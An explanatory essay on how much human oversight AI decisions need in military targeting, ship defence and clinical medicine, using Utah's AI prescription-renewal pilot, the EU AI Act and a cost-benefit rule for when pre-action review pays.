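# How much human oversight AI decisions need in defence and clinical medicine, and how sector experts set it

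## What oversight levels are and why sectors set their own

Human oversight of AI means arranging for people to check, change or stop an AI system's decisions. Armed forces and health services both use AI in decisions that can injure or kill, and someone has to decide how much checking each task needs, and when. Each such arrangement is an oversight level. For example, a doctor might sign every decision at one level and look through a batch of them a month later at another.

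In a hypothetical case, an army's AI system analyses drone images and radio intercepts and proposes a building as a target because the activity around it resembles that of a command post. In a real case, the company Doctronic has run an AI system in Utah since January 2026 that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for high blood pressure, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). When a patient requests a renewal online, the system checks for new warning signs, drug interactions and contraindications, and decides whether the existing prescription still seems right (Medical Economics, 2026). If so, it sends a pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days. If it detects something unusual or is uncertain, the case goes to a human clinician.

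### The four levels

Either decision could fall under any of four arrangements.

| Oversight level | The building | The blood-pressure renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The system marks the building on a map. Officers do their own analysis and a commander decides. | The system tells a doctor that a renewal is due and looks safe. The doctor writes it. |
| Review before action | The system prepares the strike and waits for a person to approve it. | The system drafts the renewal, and a doctor approves it before the pharmacy receives it. |
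| Supervision during action | The system attacks by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. | The system sends renewals by itself while a clinician watches the queue and can halt it. |
| Audit after action | The system attacks by itself and investigators examine the strike later. | The system sends renewals by itself and a doctor reads some or all of them later. |

Review before an AI acts is often called "human in the loop", and supervision while it acts is often called "human on the loop". The two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a doctor is away from the desk, a prescription renewal that needs approval waits, while one that only needs supervision goes through.

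These labels leave out two distinctions that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made in a talk at a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues include the talk in the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The first distinction is whether people check every output or only selected samples. The second is whether the law always requires the check or an affected person has to ask for it. An audit of every renewal within a day and an audit of one in a hundred at the end of the year are both audits after action, but they give patients very different protection.

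The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's watchdog for its own institutions, questions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) whether advice only is the most cautious level, even though a person formally decides everything. A decision-support tool has already selected the data that matter and drawn inferences from them before it shows anyone a recommendation. If the person then accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the decision is in effect automated. The EDPS's example is Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 deployed a tool to sort people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. This evidence comes from observers' accounts, with no count of how often officers overrode the tool. Still, the EDPS sensibly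 advises organisations to oversee a tool as if it acted alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. That includes a tool that lists buildings for a commander who accepts nearly all of them.

Choosing an oversight level also does not guarantee that the person can do the job. Langer and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. For the doctor with a queue of renewals, these mean seeing enough of the patient's history to spot a mistake, having the power to block the order, staying attentive through the hundredth routine case, and wanting to catch errors more than to clear the queue. Specialists from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science arrived at this list by debating it at a seminar. They proposed ways to measure effectiveness but did not measure it.

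### A level belongs to a task

The right level of oversight can change while the model stays the same, so it makes little sense to ask how much a given model needs. In Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, the level changes with the number of patients, even for the same software and drug. According to Healthesystems, the pilot's terms require a physician to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they are sent to pharmacies (review before action). For the next 1,000 patients, every decision is reviewed afterwards (audit after action). Medical Economics gives the first limit as 250 decisions in each drug class. Associated Press reporter Perrone (2026) wrote in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that human doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026 and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

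Tasks inside one organisation can differ just as much. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose identifying the scenario, assessing its risk, and then choosing oversight to match. In clinical trials, for example, they want a researcher to confirm an AI system's selections when it screens volunteers for eligibility. They let AI process reports of non-serious side effects alone and pass on those it cannot handle, such as reports where the seriousness is in doubt. In their example of a third category, "human in command", a researcher approves, modifies or rejects the system's predictions of safety risks. That example is hard to tell apart from review before action. "In command" describes who holds final authority, and a person can hold that at any of the four levels.

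People also shape an AI system's decisions long before it makes any. Utah limits its system's use to a list of 192 drugs. The system can't renew a drug that is off the list, so no one has to decide who reviews that renewal. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considers whether to allow renewals only when the patient's health record from an ordinary in-person provider is available. For the building, a commander could confine the system to one area and a few hours, and engineers could test it beforehand on images of schools and hospitals.

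Experts disagree about whether safeguards set before deployment count as oversight. One working group at Dagstuhl held that design and training make oversight possible but are not oversight themselves. The EDPS accepts that oversight can happen before deployment, but considers real-time oversight the most consequential because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. The term matters less than how the safeguards depend on one another. Langer and colleagues describe human oversight as the last layer of protection, and a system limited to a few well-understood drugs leaves fewer errors for human overseers to catch.

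### Why general law leaves the level open

The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission describes as the world's first comprehensive law on AI, does not set an oversight level for each kind of task. Article 14, its rule on human oversight, covers "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its function and purpose, so the Act also ties oversight to the task.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the provision as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, either builds the measures in or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people who oversee the system must be able to

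- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These are all abilities, so a hospital could not learn from them whether a doctor must sign each renewal or may watch a queue of them. Article 14 prescribes a concrete check only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

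The article seems to rule out relying only on audit after action for high-risk systems. Lauber-Rönsberg reads it as requiring oversight during use, by someone able to intervene. It is unclear how far this requirement goes, and the lawyers at Dagstuhl left open whether the Act permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk settings at all.

The Act's drafters meant technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated. A full set would help, but probably would not settle the level of oversight either. As the legal working group at Dagstuhl pointed out, any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative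 judgment. A standard can specify how a stop button should work, but someone still has to judge how many wrong renewals are tolerable to keep patients from running out of their pills.

Article 14 also does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain tasks in policing, employment and access to public services. For AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

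The 2026 negotiations settled that AI medical devices can count as high-risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Under the Act, they do if the device, or the product in which the AI is a safety component, needs assessment by an outside body. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that do these assessments, adds that the Act's requirements apply to these devices directly. However, they may not apply in full. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and there it can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Hogan Lovells describe a separate Commission proposal to remove medical devices from most of the Act and leave them to medical device law. So even in medicine, the sector's own rules on oversight may replace the general one.

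Article 14 does not apply in the case of the building, because the Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2026) shows the same wording after the July amendments. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used. If a civilian rescue service borrowed the army's system to find collapsed houses, the Act would apply to that use, but it would not apply to a civilian mapping tool that an army took over for targeting. A contributor to Verfassungsblog notes that national security, which is excluded, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which is not.

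That leaves much of the choice to the sectors, which is where Kandikatla and Radeljić think it belongs. They worry that the degree of oversight will otherwise depend on cost, political system and whoever has the most influence, and they would tie it to each sector's safety standards and desired outcomes. They illustrate their method with examples but do not test whether it leads to fewer errors. The method also assumes that someone in the sector can judge the risk.

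### Who the experts are, and what they decide

A sector expert is a person qualified by practice in the field where the AI is used. For the renewal, the experts are doctors who prescribe blood-pressure drugs and pharmacists who dispense them. For the building, they are commanders, intelligence and targeting officers, military lawyers and weapons safety engineers. The engineer who trained the model may know its error rate better than these experts do, but has no special knowledge of what a missed drug interaction does to a patient.

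Experts can have three roles in oversight. They can set the oversight threshold, which is the level of risk, error rate or reversibility at which a stricter level of oversight becomes compulsory. They can also review each decision, or approve the system before it is used. These roles are easy to confuse because one profession may fill all three.

In Utah these roles went to different people. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved the pilot under a scheme that lets officials waive laws for promising AI companies. Its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page presents renewals as routine, guideline-based work that AI can take over from clinicians. Perrone reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. Doctors do the reviewing, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. The state's medical licensing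 board was not involved, and its head told Perrone that members learned of the programme from the news.

In March, 11 members of that board asked the state to halt the programme. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called it "imperative that professionals with medical backgrounds review all proposals prior to implementation". The board objects that the state decided without it whether doctors should still check orders beforehand after the 250th patient. The state can answer that doctors were checking every order, but a doctor who can refuse a bad renewal still has no say in where that threshold is set.

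Under the EU's AI Act, the provider identifies the oversight measures, the deployer assigns a person to carry them out, and for some systems an independent body assesses whether the product meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 14, the overseer is expected to understand the system, but the article does not require the provider to ask a clinician which measures to choose.

In defence, one person may have two of the roles. A commander sets a threshold by ordering that the system may propose buildings as targets but never attack one without approval. The same commander carries out a review when they study the images of a particular building and approve the strike. US weapons policy handles approval of the system itself separately from the conduct of any single attack.

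## How stakes, reversibility and time differ, and what follows for review

Anyone who sets an oversight threshold has to estimate how much harm a wrong decision would do, how much of that harm could be undone, and how long a check would take. These estimates differ between tasks in the same sector, so a single rule for each sector works badly. If military decisions were all irreversible and doctors could usually correct medical ones later, a person should approve each military decision, and an audit would often be enough for medical ones. That reasoning fits the building and the blood-pressure renewal well enough, but it fits other tasks in defence and medicine poorly.

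### Six tasks compared

In the table and the text below it, "reversibility" means the share of the harm from a wrong decision that people can still undo once they find the error.

| Task | Worst outcome, and for whom | What people can undo, and for how long | Time to decide | Volume | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike | Civilians die at a site that planners took for a military one | Everything until launch; none of the deaths afterwards | Hours to months, or minutes if planners hurry | Over 1,000 targets in one day | Survivors, journalists and outside investigators report them; the military may confirm them late or never |
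| Defence of a ship against missiles | The crew dies if a missile gets through; friendly aircrew or airline passengers die if the ship fires at the wrong aircraft | Almost nothing once the ship has fired | 9 to 20 seconds | 51 engagements in one ship's deployment of almost eight months | Within minutes, if the aircraft was friendly |
| Military maintenance forecasting | Aircrew and passengers die after a missed fault | Everything until the part fails, which may take months | Days to months | Continuous, across whole fleets | A mechanic opens up a healthy part, or a part fails in use |
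| Prescription renewal | The patient dies, for example from a bleed | The rest of a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply, but not a bleed that has already happened | Days, until the pills run out | 2,317 requests in Utah in nine months | A pharmacist queries the order, the patient has symptoms, or a doctor notices at the next visit |
| Reading a screening mammogram | A woman dies of a cancer that the reader missed | A needless recall, within weeks; a missed cancer only until it spreads | Days to weeks | Millions a year in a large country | A biopsy rules cancer out; a missed cancer shows up as a lump or at a later screening |
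| Automated insulin dosing | The wearer dies of low blood sugar | The dose stays in the body, but sugar counteracts it if someone acts within minutes to hours | About 5 minutes | Up to 288 adjustments a day for each wearer | A sensor alarm or symptoms, within minutes to hours |

The strike figures come from the US war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that marks possible targets in drone and satellite video, ranks the weapons that could reach them and lets a user order the attack. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds across the whole force. That is ten times what was possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the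 Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The best public account of how much time ship defence allows comes from the commander of USS Carney, a destroyer that spent the winter of 2023–24 shooting down missiles and drones from the Houthi movement in Yemen. The commander told reporters that an engagement with a ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, 2024). In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was coming at them and whether they could reach it, and then make sure nobody was on deck. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* gives a little over 400 engagements for the whole US Navy in the Red Sea by January 2025, a small number by medical standards. But the engagements came in clusters, and the Carney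 faced 19 threats on a single October day.

An error can be found quickly and still be irreversible. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy jets that its crew had tagged as unknown instead of friendly. The first jet's crew ejected, and the second missile passed a plane-length or two behind its target. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the call "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio while the engagement was still unfolding, but the officer who could have ordered a halt did not do so for almost five minutes. People made these decisions without an AI choosing the target, and the data link and the system that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts more weight on poor joint training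 and the crew's failure to back up its captain than on the equipment.

The renewal figure comes from data that Doctronic reported to Utah and journalists then obtained. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026 and that the AI completed fewer than 600. One doctor could read all the requests, which averaged eight or nine a day. Insulin pump software, by contrast, typically adjusts the dose every five minutes from the readings of a glucose sensor under the skin, and no clinic could approve 288 adjustments a day for each patient.

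### How tasks vary inside each sector

Most errors in military maintenance forecasting are easy to correct. Software uses sensor data to forecast which part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. If the forecast is a false alarm, a mechanic opens a gearbox unnecessarily. If the software misses a fault, mechanics can still find it another way before the part breaks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the services had pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. In effect, they were using AI only for advice, perhaps too cautiously. Army and Navy officials gave GAO examples of forecasts that may have prevented accidents on the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 jet, but the services mostly lacked the measurements to check them. As of January 2026, the Army still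 had not told GAO how it would measure results.

Having a long time to correct a problem helps only if someone uses it. The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, had 12 accidents of the most serious class within four years. Seven involved parts failures of kinds that the Navy had already identified as major problems, according to Defense One (2025). Separately, GAO found 28 unresolved safety risks on the Osprey, with a median age of about nine years. The Navy's review recommends a system that monitors gearbox vibration, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). More warnings would be useful, but people already had plenty. Reversibility therefore depends on the organisation as well as the machine, and a planner who writes "months to correct" should check how often similar problems have been corrected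 within months.

Insulin dosing has more in common with ship defence than with prescription renewal. Nobody can remove a dose from the body, and a sleeping person may not notice falling blood sugar. A clinician can still choose the patient, set limits on the pump and make sure the alarm works.

A mammogram can be misread in two ways, and one is much harder to reverse. A false alarm brings a woman back for more images and perhaps a biopsy, which is frightening and sometimes painful but mostly over in weeks. A missed cancer may have spread before anyone looks again. A single figure for the whole task would hide this difference, and also that a clinician examines the woman after a recall, while an "all clear" sends her home. If a screening service has only enough radiologists to review half of an AI system's readings, a missed error does more harm among the all-clears, although there are many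 more of them than recalls.

In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed separate conditions for renewing several drugs on Doctronic's list, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns in public. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for disturbed heart rhythm, from the list. Patients on the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would answer questions about bruising, bleeding and planned surgery before each refill, and a "yes" to any of them would send the request to a physician. Their first supply would last 30 days, and they would have to see a physician at about day 90. For chlorthalidone, a pill for high blood pressure, the Office asked for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

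The 30-day supply is a good idea that could be used for other tasks. The Office made errors easier to reverse instead of adding a reviewer, since the 30-day supply limits how long a wrong renewal can run before someone has to look at the patient again.

Planned strikes fit the simple view best, because nobody can undo a death. They also leave time to check before launch, which ship defence does not. On 28 February 2026 a missile strike, probably American, hit a primary school in Minab in southern Iran. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that US officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old target data, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were in the software that planners used to develop targets. The Pentagon has not confirmed this account. If it is right, the planners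 had time for review and chose not to use it.

### Differences that do separate the sectors

An enemy tries to make a military AI system fail, whereas a tumour can be hard to see but does not try to evade detection. In Ukraine, automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, according to one person interviewed by Air Force Times. The same article cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports large improvements since then, so the 60% figure is out of date. The drop in bad conditions still matters, because an error rate measured in clear weather against an enemy's past tactics may be far too low for the next battle. Medicine has a milder version of this problem because some patients lie to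 get drugs. Utah's list excludes controlled substances, the drugs people most often lie to get.

The two cases also differ in consent. A patient asks for the renewal, pays $4 for it and can go to a doctor instead, whereas nobody in the proposed target building has agreed to be subject to the decision.

The sectors also differ in how much outsiders learn about what happened. Maven runs on classified networks. After Minab, the monitoring group Airwars spent months combing public sources and identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that five months after the strike the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released any findings. In Utah, according to Healthesystems, Doctronic must send the state a monthly report of requests, acceptances and refusals during the first phase, with the physician's decision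 on each, and pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI. Medical records can still miss harm, because a patient who has a bleed may turn up at a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic. Armed forces do investigate some errors well. The Navy published a 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg incident, in which the victims were its own aircrew, within a year. The pilot described the ejection to squadron mates, and a third party posted the account on social media.

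Failing to act does harm in both sectors, but in medicine it usually harms the same person a wrong action would. A patient who might bleed if a blood thinner is wrongly renewed might also have a stroke without it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stresses the harm of delay, citing an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medication and noting that a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The estimate covers every reason for not taking medication, including cost, side effects and forgetting. Nobody knows what share comes from slow renewals, so the estimate is evidence that delay can matter but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

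In a strike decision, the two possible errors harm different people. An army that leaves a real command post alone may lose its own soldiers, while one that hits the wrong building kills strangers. Someone has to decide how many of one group to risk for the other. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that this trade-off should be settled in advance, in doctrine, in rules of engagement and by political leaders, and never by an operator under time pressure. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution in applying medical decision methods to war.

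### A rule for when review pays

These considerations fit into one comparison. Review before action pays when

p × d × (1 − r) × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × M

where

- p is the AI's error rate;
- d is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error;
- r is reversibility, from 0 (nothing can be undone) to 1 (everything can);
- L is the loss from an error that nobody corrects;
- c is the cost of the review itself;
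- w is the expected loss from the delay;
- f is the rate at which reviewers overturn correct decisions;
- M is the loss from overturning one.

The left side is the loss that review prevents. It includes only the fraction (1 − r) of the harm because an audit could have undone the rest. The right side is the loss that review causes, including the good decisions that reviewers spoil.

The figures below are all invented, in arbitrary units, and serve only to show how the rule behaves.

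| | Renewal | Renewal, nothing reversible | Planned strike | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| d | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| r | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Review saves | 12 | 60 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Review costs | 17 | 17 | 8,000 | over 10,000,000 |
| Result | Audit is enough | Review pays | Review pays | Decide earlier |

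The downsides of reviewing the renewal add up to 17: 2 for the doctor's time, 5 for the delay and about 10 for correct renewals that the doctor wrongly blocks (f = 0.02, M = 500). Review prevents harm of only 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 12, so it isn't worthwhile. If none of the harm were reversible, the same review would prevent harm of 60 and be well worth doing. Review could therefore become worthwhile if the renewal were for an anti-clotting drug instead of a blood-pressure pill, even if the AI made just as many mistakes.

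Audit is enough only if it finds the errors. If doctors read only one renewal in ten afterwards and nothing else brings mistakes to light, people can undo only a tenth as much, and r drops from 0.8 to 0.08. Review then saves 55 and is clearly better. If doctors read every renewal afterwards, they spend as much time as they would on review beforehand, so the 2 no longer counts against review, but the other 15 still does. Auditing everything is therefore still slightly better than review.

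For the strike, review costs roughly 8,000: 1,000 for reviewers' time, 2,000 for delay and about 5,000 for valid strikes wrongly stopped (f = 0.02, M = 250,000). It saves 60,000, so review would still be worth doing after a large error in any one input except d, the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch. If d were below about 8%, review would cost more than it saved.

Missile defence has the same error rate and the same loss from an error, but a person with a few seconds to review catches few errors, so d falls to 0.1 and review saves only 10,000. While the system waits for approval, the missile hits the ship, a loss of 10,000,000. The result would hold under much milder assumptions, because if approval raised the chance of losing the ship by only one in a thousand, the added expected loss would cancel the entire saving.

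A person still decides, but earlier, when switching the system on. A captain can take an hour over that decision without losing anything, and it then covers every engagement during the watch. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory say that live supervision may be impossible in point defence, for example, because the response has to be so fast. As possible substitutes, they describe limits on where and when the system operates and what it may do, set responses to particular situations, and criteria for aborting. The weakness of deciding early is that the captain has to foresee the situations the system will face. On the Gettysburg, observers believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A captain with the same false belief could have switched on an automatic system, which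 could then have shot down the same jet.

In the Modern War Institute essay, Santoro goes further and argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest, because operators are stressed, rushed and no better informed than the system. He would have them monitor the whole system for drift rather than intervene in individual decisions. Under the rule, he seems to conflate high stakes with haste. High stakes raise L, which favours review, while haste lowers d and raises w, which counts against it. Ship defence involves both, and he is right about that case. A planned strike has high stakes but no haste unless the planners create it.

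### The medical version of the rule

Medicine has had a rule of this kind for over forty years. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who suspects a disease and can leave the patient untreated, order a test or treat straight away. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the doctor's decision and the change is worth the test's risk and trouble.

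Review of an AI decision works like such a test. The disease is an error by the AI, and the treatment is to overturn its decision. The d and f of the rule are the test's rates of true and false alarms. Solving the rule for p gives the lower threshold:

p = (c + w + f × M) / (d × (1 − r) × L + f × M)

With the invented renewal figures, this is 17 / 1,210, or 1.4%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, an audit is enough. The same figures give an upper threshold of about 37%, above which the AI isn't worth checking and the clinic would do better to send every patient to a doctor. No health service would knowingly run a system with an average error rate near 37%, but the upper threshold still matters because p can also be the chance of error in a single case. TechTarget reports that Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Presumably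 it escalates the cases in which its own answer would be least reliable.

If no test is available, the two thresholds merge into one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic formula for the probability of disease above which treatment is justified, 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%.

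Their paper also contains two warnings that apply to reviewing AI, one of which is about double counting. The classic formula assumes that the probability of disease and the size of the loss are independent. That assumption fails when doctors define the disease by the event they want to prevent, such as a new blood clot. A hospital could easily make this mistake with p. If it counts only the renewals that hurt somebody as errors, p is already a rate of harm, so L must be the loss when a patient is hurt. If the hospital instead averaged the loss over all faulty renewals, most of them harmless, it would count the low risk of harm twice.

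The other warning is that the threshold for acting depends on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the decision-maker minds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an anti-clotting drug prevents 80% of new clots and causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients. A patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot should take the drug if the risk of a new clot is above 2.5%. One who minds a bleed twice as much should take it only if the risk is above 5%. Both can have the facts right and still differ on when to take the drug. L and M contain the same sort of judgement, and in a strike the people who would bear L have no part in making it.

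Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors have not widely adopted the threshold model, partly because its answers seemed implausibly far from their actual practice. A rule for reviewing AI could also fail to be widely adopted. Such a rule is probably most useful for finding out which input people disagree about. For example, if a doctor and a company reach different answers on renewals, it could help them see that they agree about the error rate but disagree about how quickly anyone would notice a bleed.

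### What the rule leaves out

The inputs are uncertain, and small changes in them can change the answer. In the renewal example, review is worthwhile if the error rate is above 1.4%. If a pilot can only narrow the rate to between 0.5% and 2%, review saves between 6 and 24 against costs of 17, so the calculation can't show whether it is worthwhile. Estimating p from the cases that doctors have reviewed is also difficult, and studies of reviewers give widely different values for d. It is sensible to apply the rule across the whole plausible range and keep the stricter level if the answer changes within it.

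Rare catastrophes are harder for a pilot to assess, because it may never contain one. Suppose that one AI renewal in 100,000 kills a patient, a loss of 10,000,000 on the scale above, and that a reviewer would catch 60% of these cases. Review then prevents an additional average loss of 60 per renewal, five times what it prevents from all the ordinary errors together. Utah's 2,317 requests would most likely include no such case, so the pilot could have a spotless record and still miss the main reason for review. This is a reason to have pharmacists and doctors work out, drug by drug, what could kill a patient, and to keep the most dangerous drugs off the list whatever the pilot finds.

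The rule also looks at one decision at a time, as if errors were independent, which they often aren't. A faulty software update could produce the same wrong renewal for hundreds of patients in one night. The clinic could phone one patient in the morning but not hundreds, so r falls when many patients are affected. The AI and its reviewer can also share an error. Public information showed a school at the Minab site, and satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Yet reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited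 in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The rule's d may have been close to zero at Minab, however careful the reviewers were. A second reviewer using the same database would have added almost nothing, while a recent photograph might have been enough to reveal the error.

Over the years, review also keeps people able to do the work, a benefit that a case-by-case rule misses. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) makes this argument about banks. It proposes scoring each job for the practical knowledge the bank would permanently lose by automating it, and for how far the bank would come to depend on AI systems that fail together. A job that scores 0.70 or more on either count stays with a person, even if automation would save money. The researchers chose the weights by consensus within their lab, the Santander AI Lab, and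 tried the method on stylised jobs, so the 0.70 threshold has no special authority. But the concern also applies to defence and clinical medicine. For example, a radiologist who has spent five years reading only the cases the AI found difficult may be a poor substitute when the system fails.

### Decisions that need a person whatever the error rates

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject the rule for killing even if every input were exact. They argue that it is wrong to kill someone unless a person has considered that life and chosen to end it. On this view, a machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets cannot grasp what a death means, so it wrongs even an enemy soldier whom it has identified correctly. Adding a large number to L for the loss of dignity would not capture the objection, because a big enough gain in accuracy would then outweigh it, and these opponents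 deny that any gain could. They treat the human decision as a condition that the system must meet before anyone applies the rule.

One reply is that accuracy saves lives too. Suppose, again with invented rates, that strikes hit the wrong place 3% of the time with human approval and 1% of the time when the system acts alone. Over 13,000 targets, that is 390 wrong strikes with human approval and 130 without. Someone who insists on human approval has to justify the 260 additional wrong strikes to the families at those sites. This is a strong reply, and I don't think the appeal to dignity fully answers it.

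But it applies only where adding a person makes the results worse. In the worked example for planned strikes, review prevents far more loss than it causes, so accuracy and dignity are both reasons to seek a person's approval. Adding a person does make the results worse in missile defence, but the target there is usually a missile, which is not owed a considered decision. The hard cases are when the target is human and time is short, such as when a crewed aircraft is closing on a ship.

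The argument from dignity also requires a person to do more than click to approve a strike. Boardman and McNeish describe the fear of "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy. That person has too little time or understanding to change anything and takes the blame afterwards. Anyone who believes a person must decide to kill should therefore also want a limit on how many strikes one person may approve in an hour. That limit would make the cost of review, c, much higher and a day of 1,000 targets much harder to staff.

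Accountability is a separate argument. A court can try a commander who orders a strike on a school, but it can't try a machine. Santoro answers in the Modern War Institute essay that military law already distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to the engineers who build a system and the officials who buy it. Critics can fairly object that when so many people are responsible, each can blame another. But a human decision does not guarantee accountability either. People were involved in choosing the target at Minab, and five months later the Pentagon had still not accepted responsibility.

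In medicine the objection to leaving a decision to AI is usually about qualifications. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those doctors meet. Evidence could satisfy that objection, but evidence of accuracy could not satisfy an objection based on dignity. Medicine can also hold a company liable without involving a doctor in every decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and proposed deleting it.

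Still, medicine also has decisions that belong to the patient, however accurately a surgeon or software can predict the outcome. An adult who understands the choice may refuse an operation that would almost certainly help, and a surgeon who operates anyway has done wrong even if the patient recovers.

Consent can also justify less review. A patient who knows the risks may reasonably prefer a prescription renewal from an AI system in minutes to an appointment in six weeks, and someone with an insulin pump agrees once to thousands of doses that no one will approve individually. Consent means little if the patient hasn't read the risks, and it can't make a dangerous drug safe to renew. But it gives a health service a reason to relax review. An army choosing targets doesn't have that reason, because the people in a targeted building cannot agree to let a machine decide.

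## How defence sets the level of human judgement

An army cannot rely on consent, so it has to set out in its own rules what a person does before a weapon fires. The United States has published unusually detailed rules. The main document is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by who selects the target and requires senior officials to approve some of them. A separate safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, governs how thoroughly engineers check a weapon's software. Neither document sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for a person to look at a target before approving an attack.

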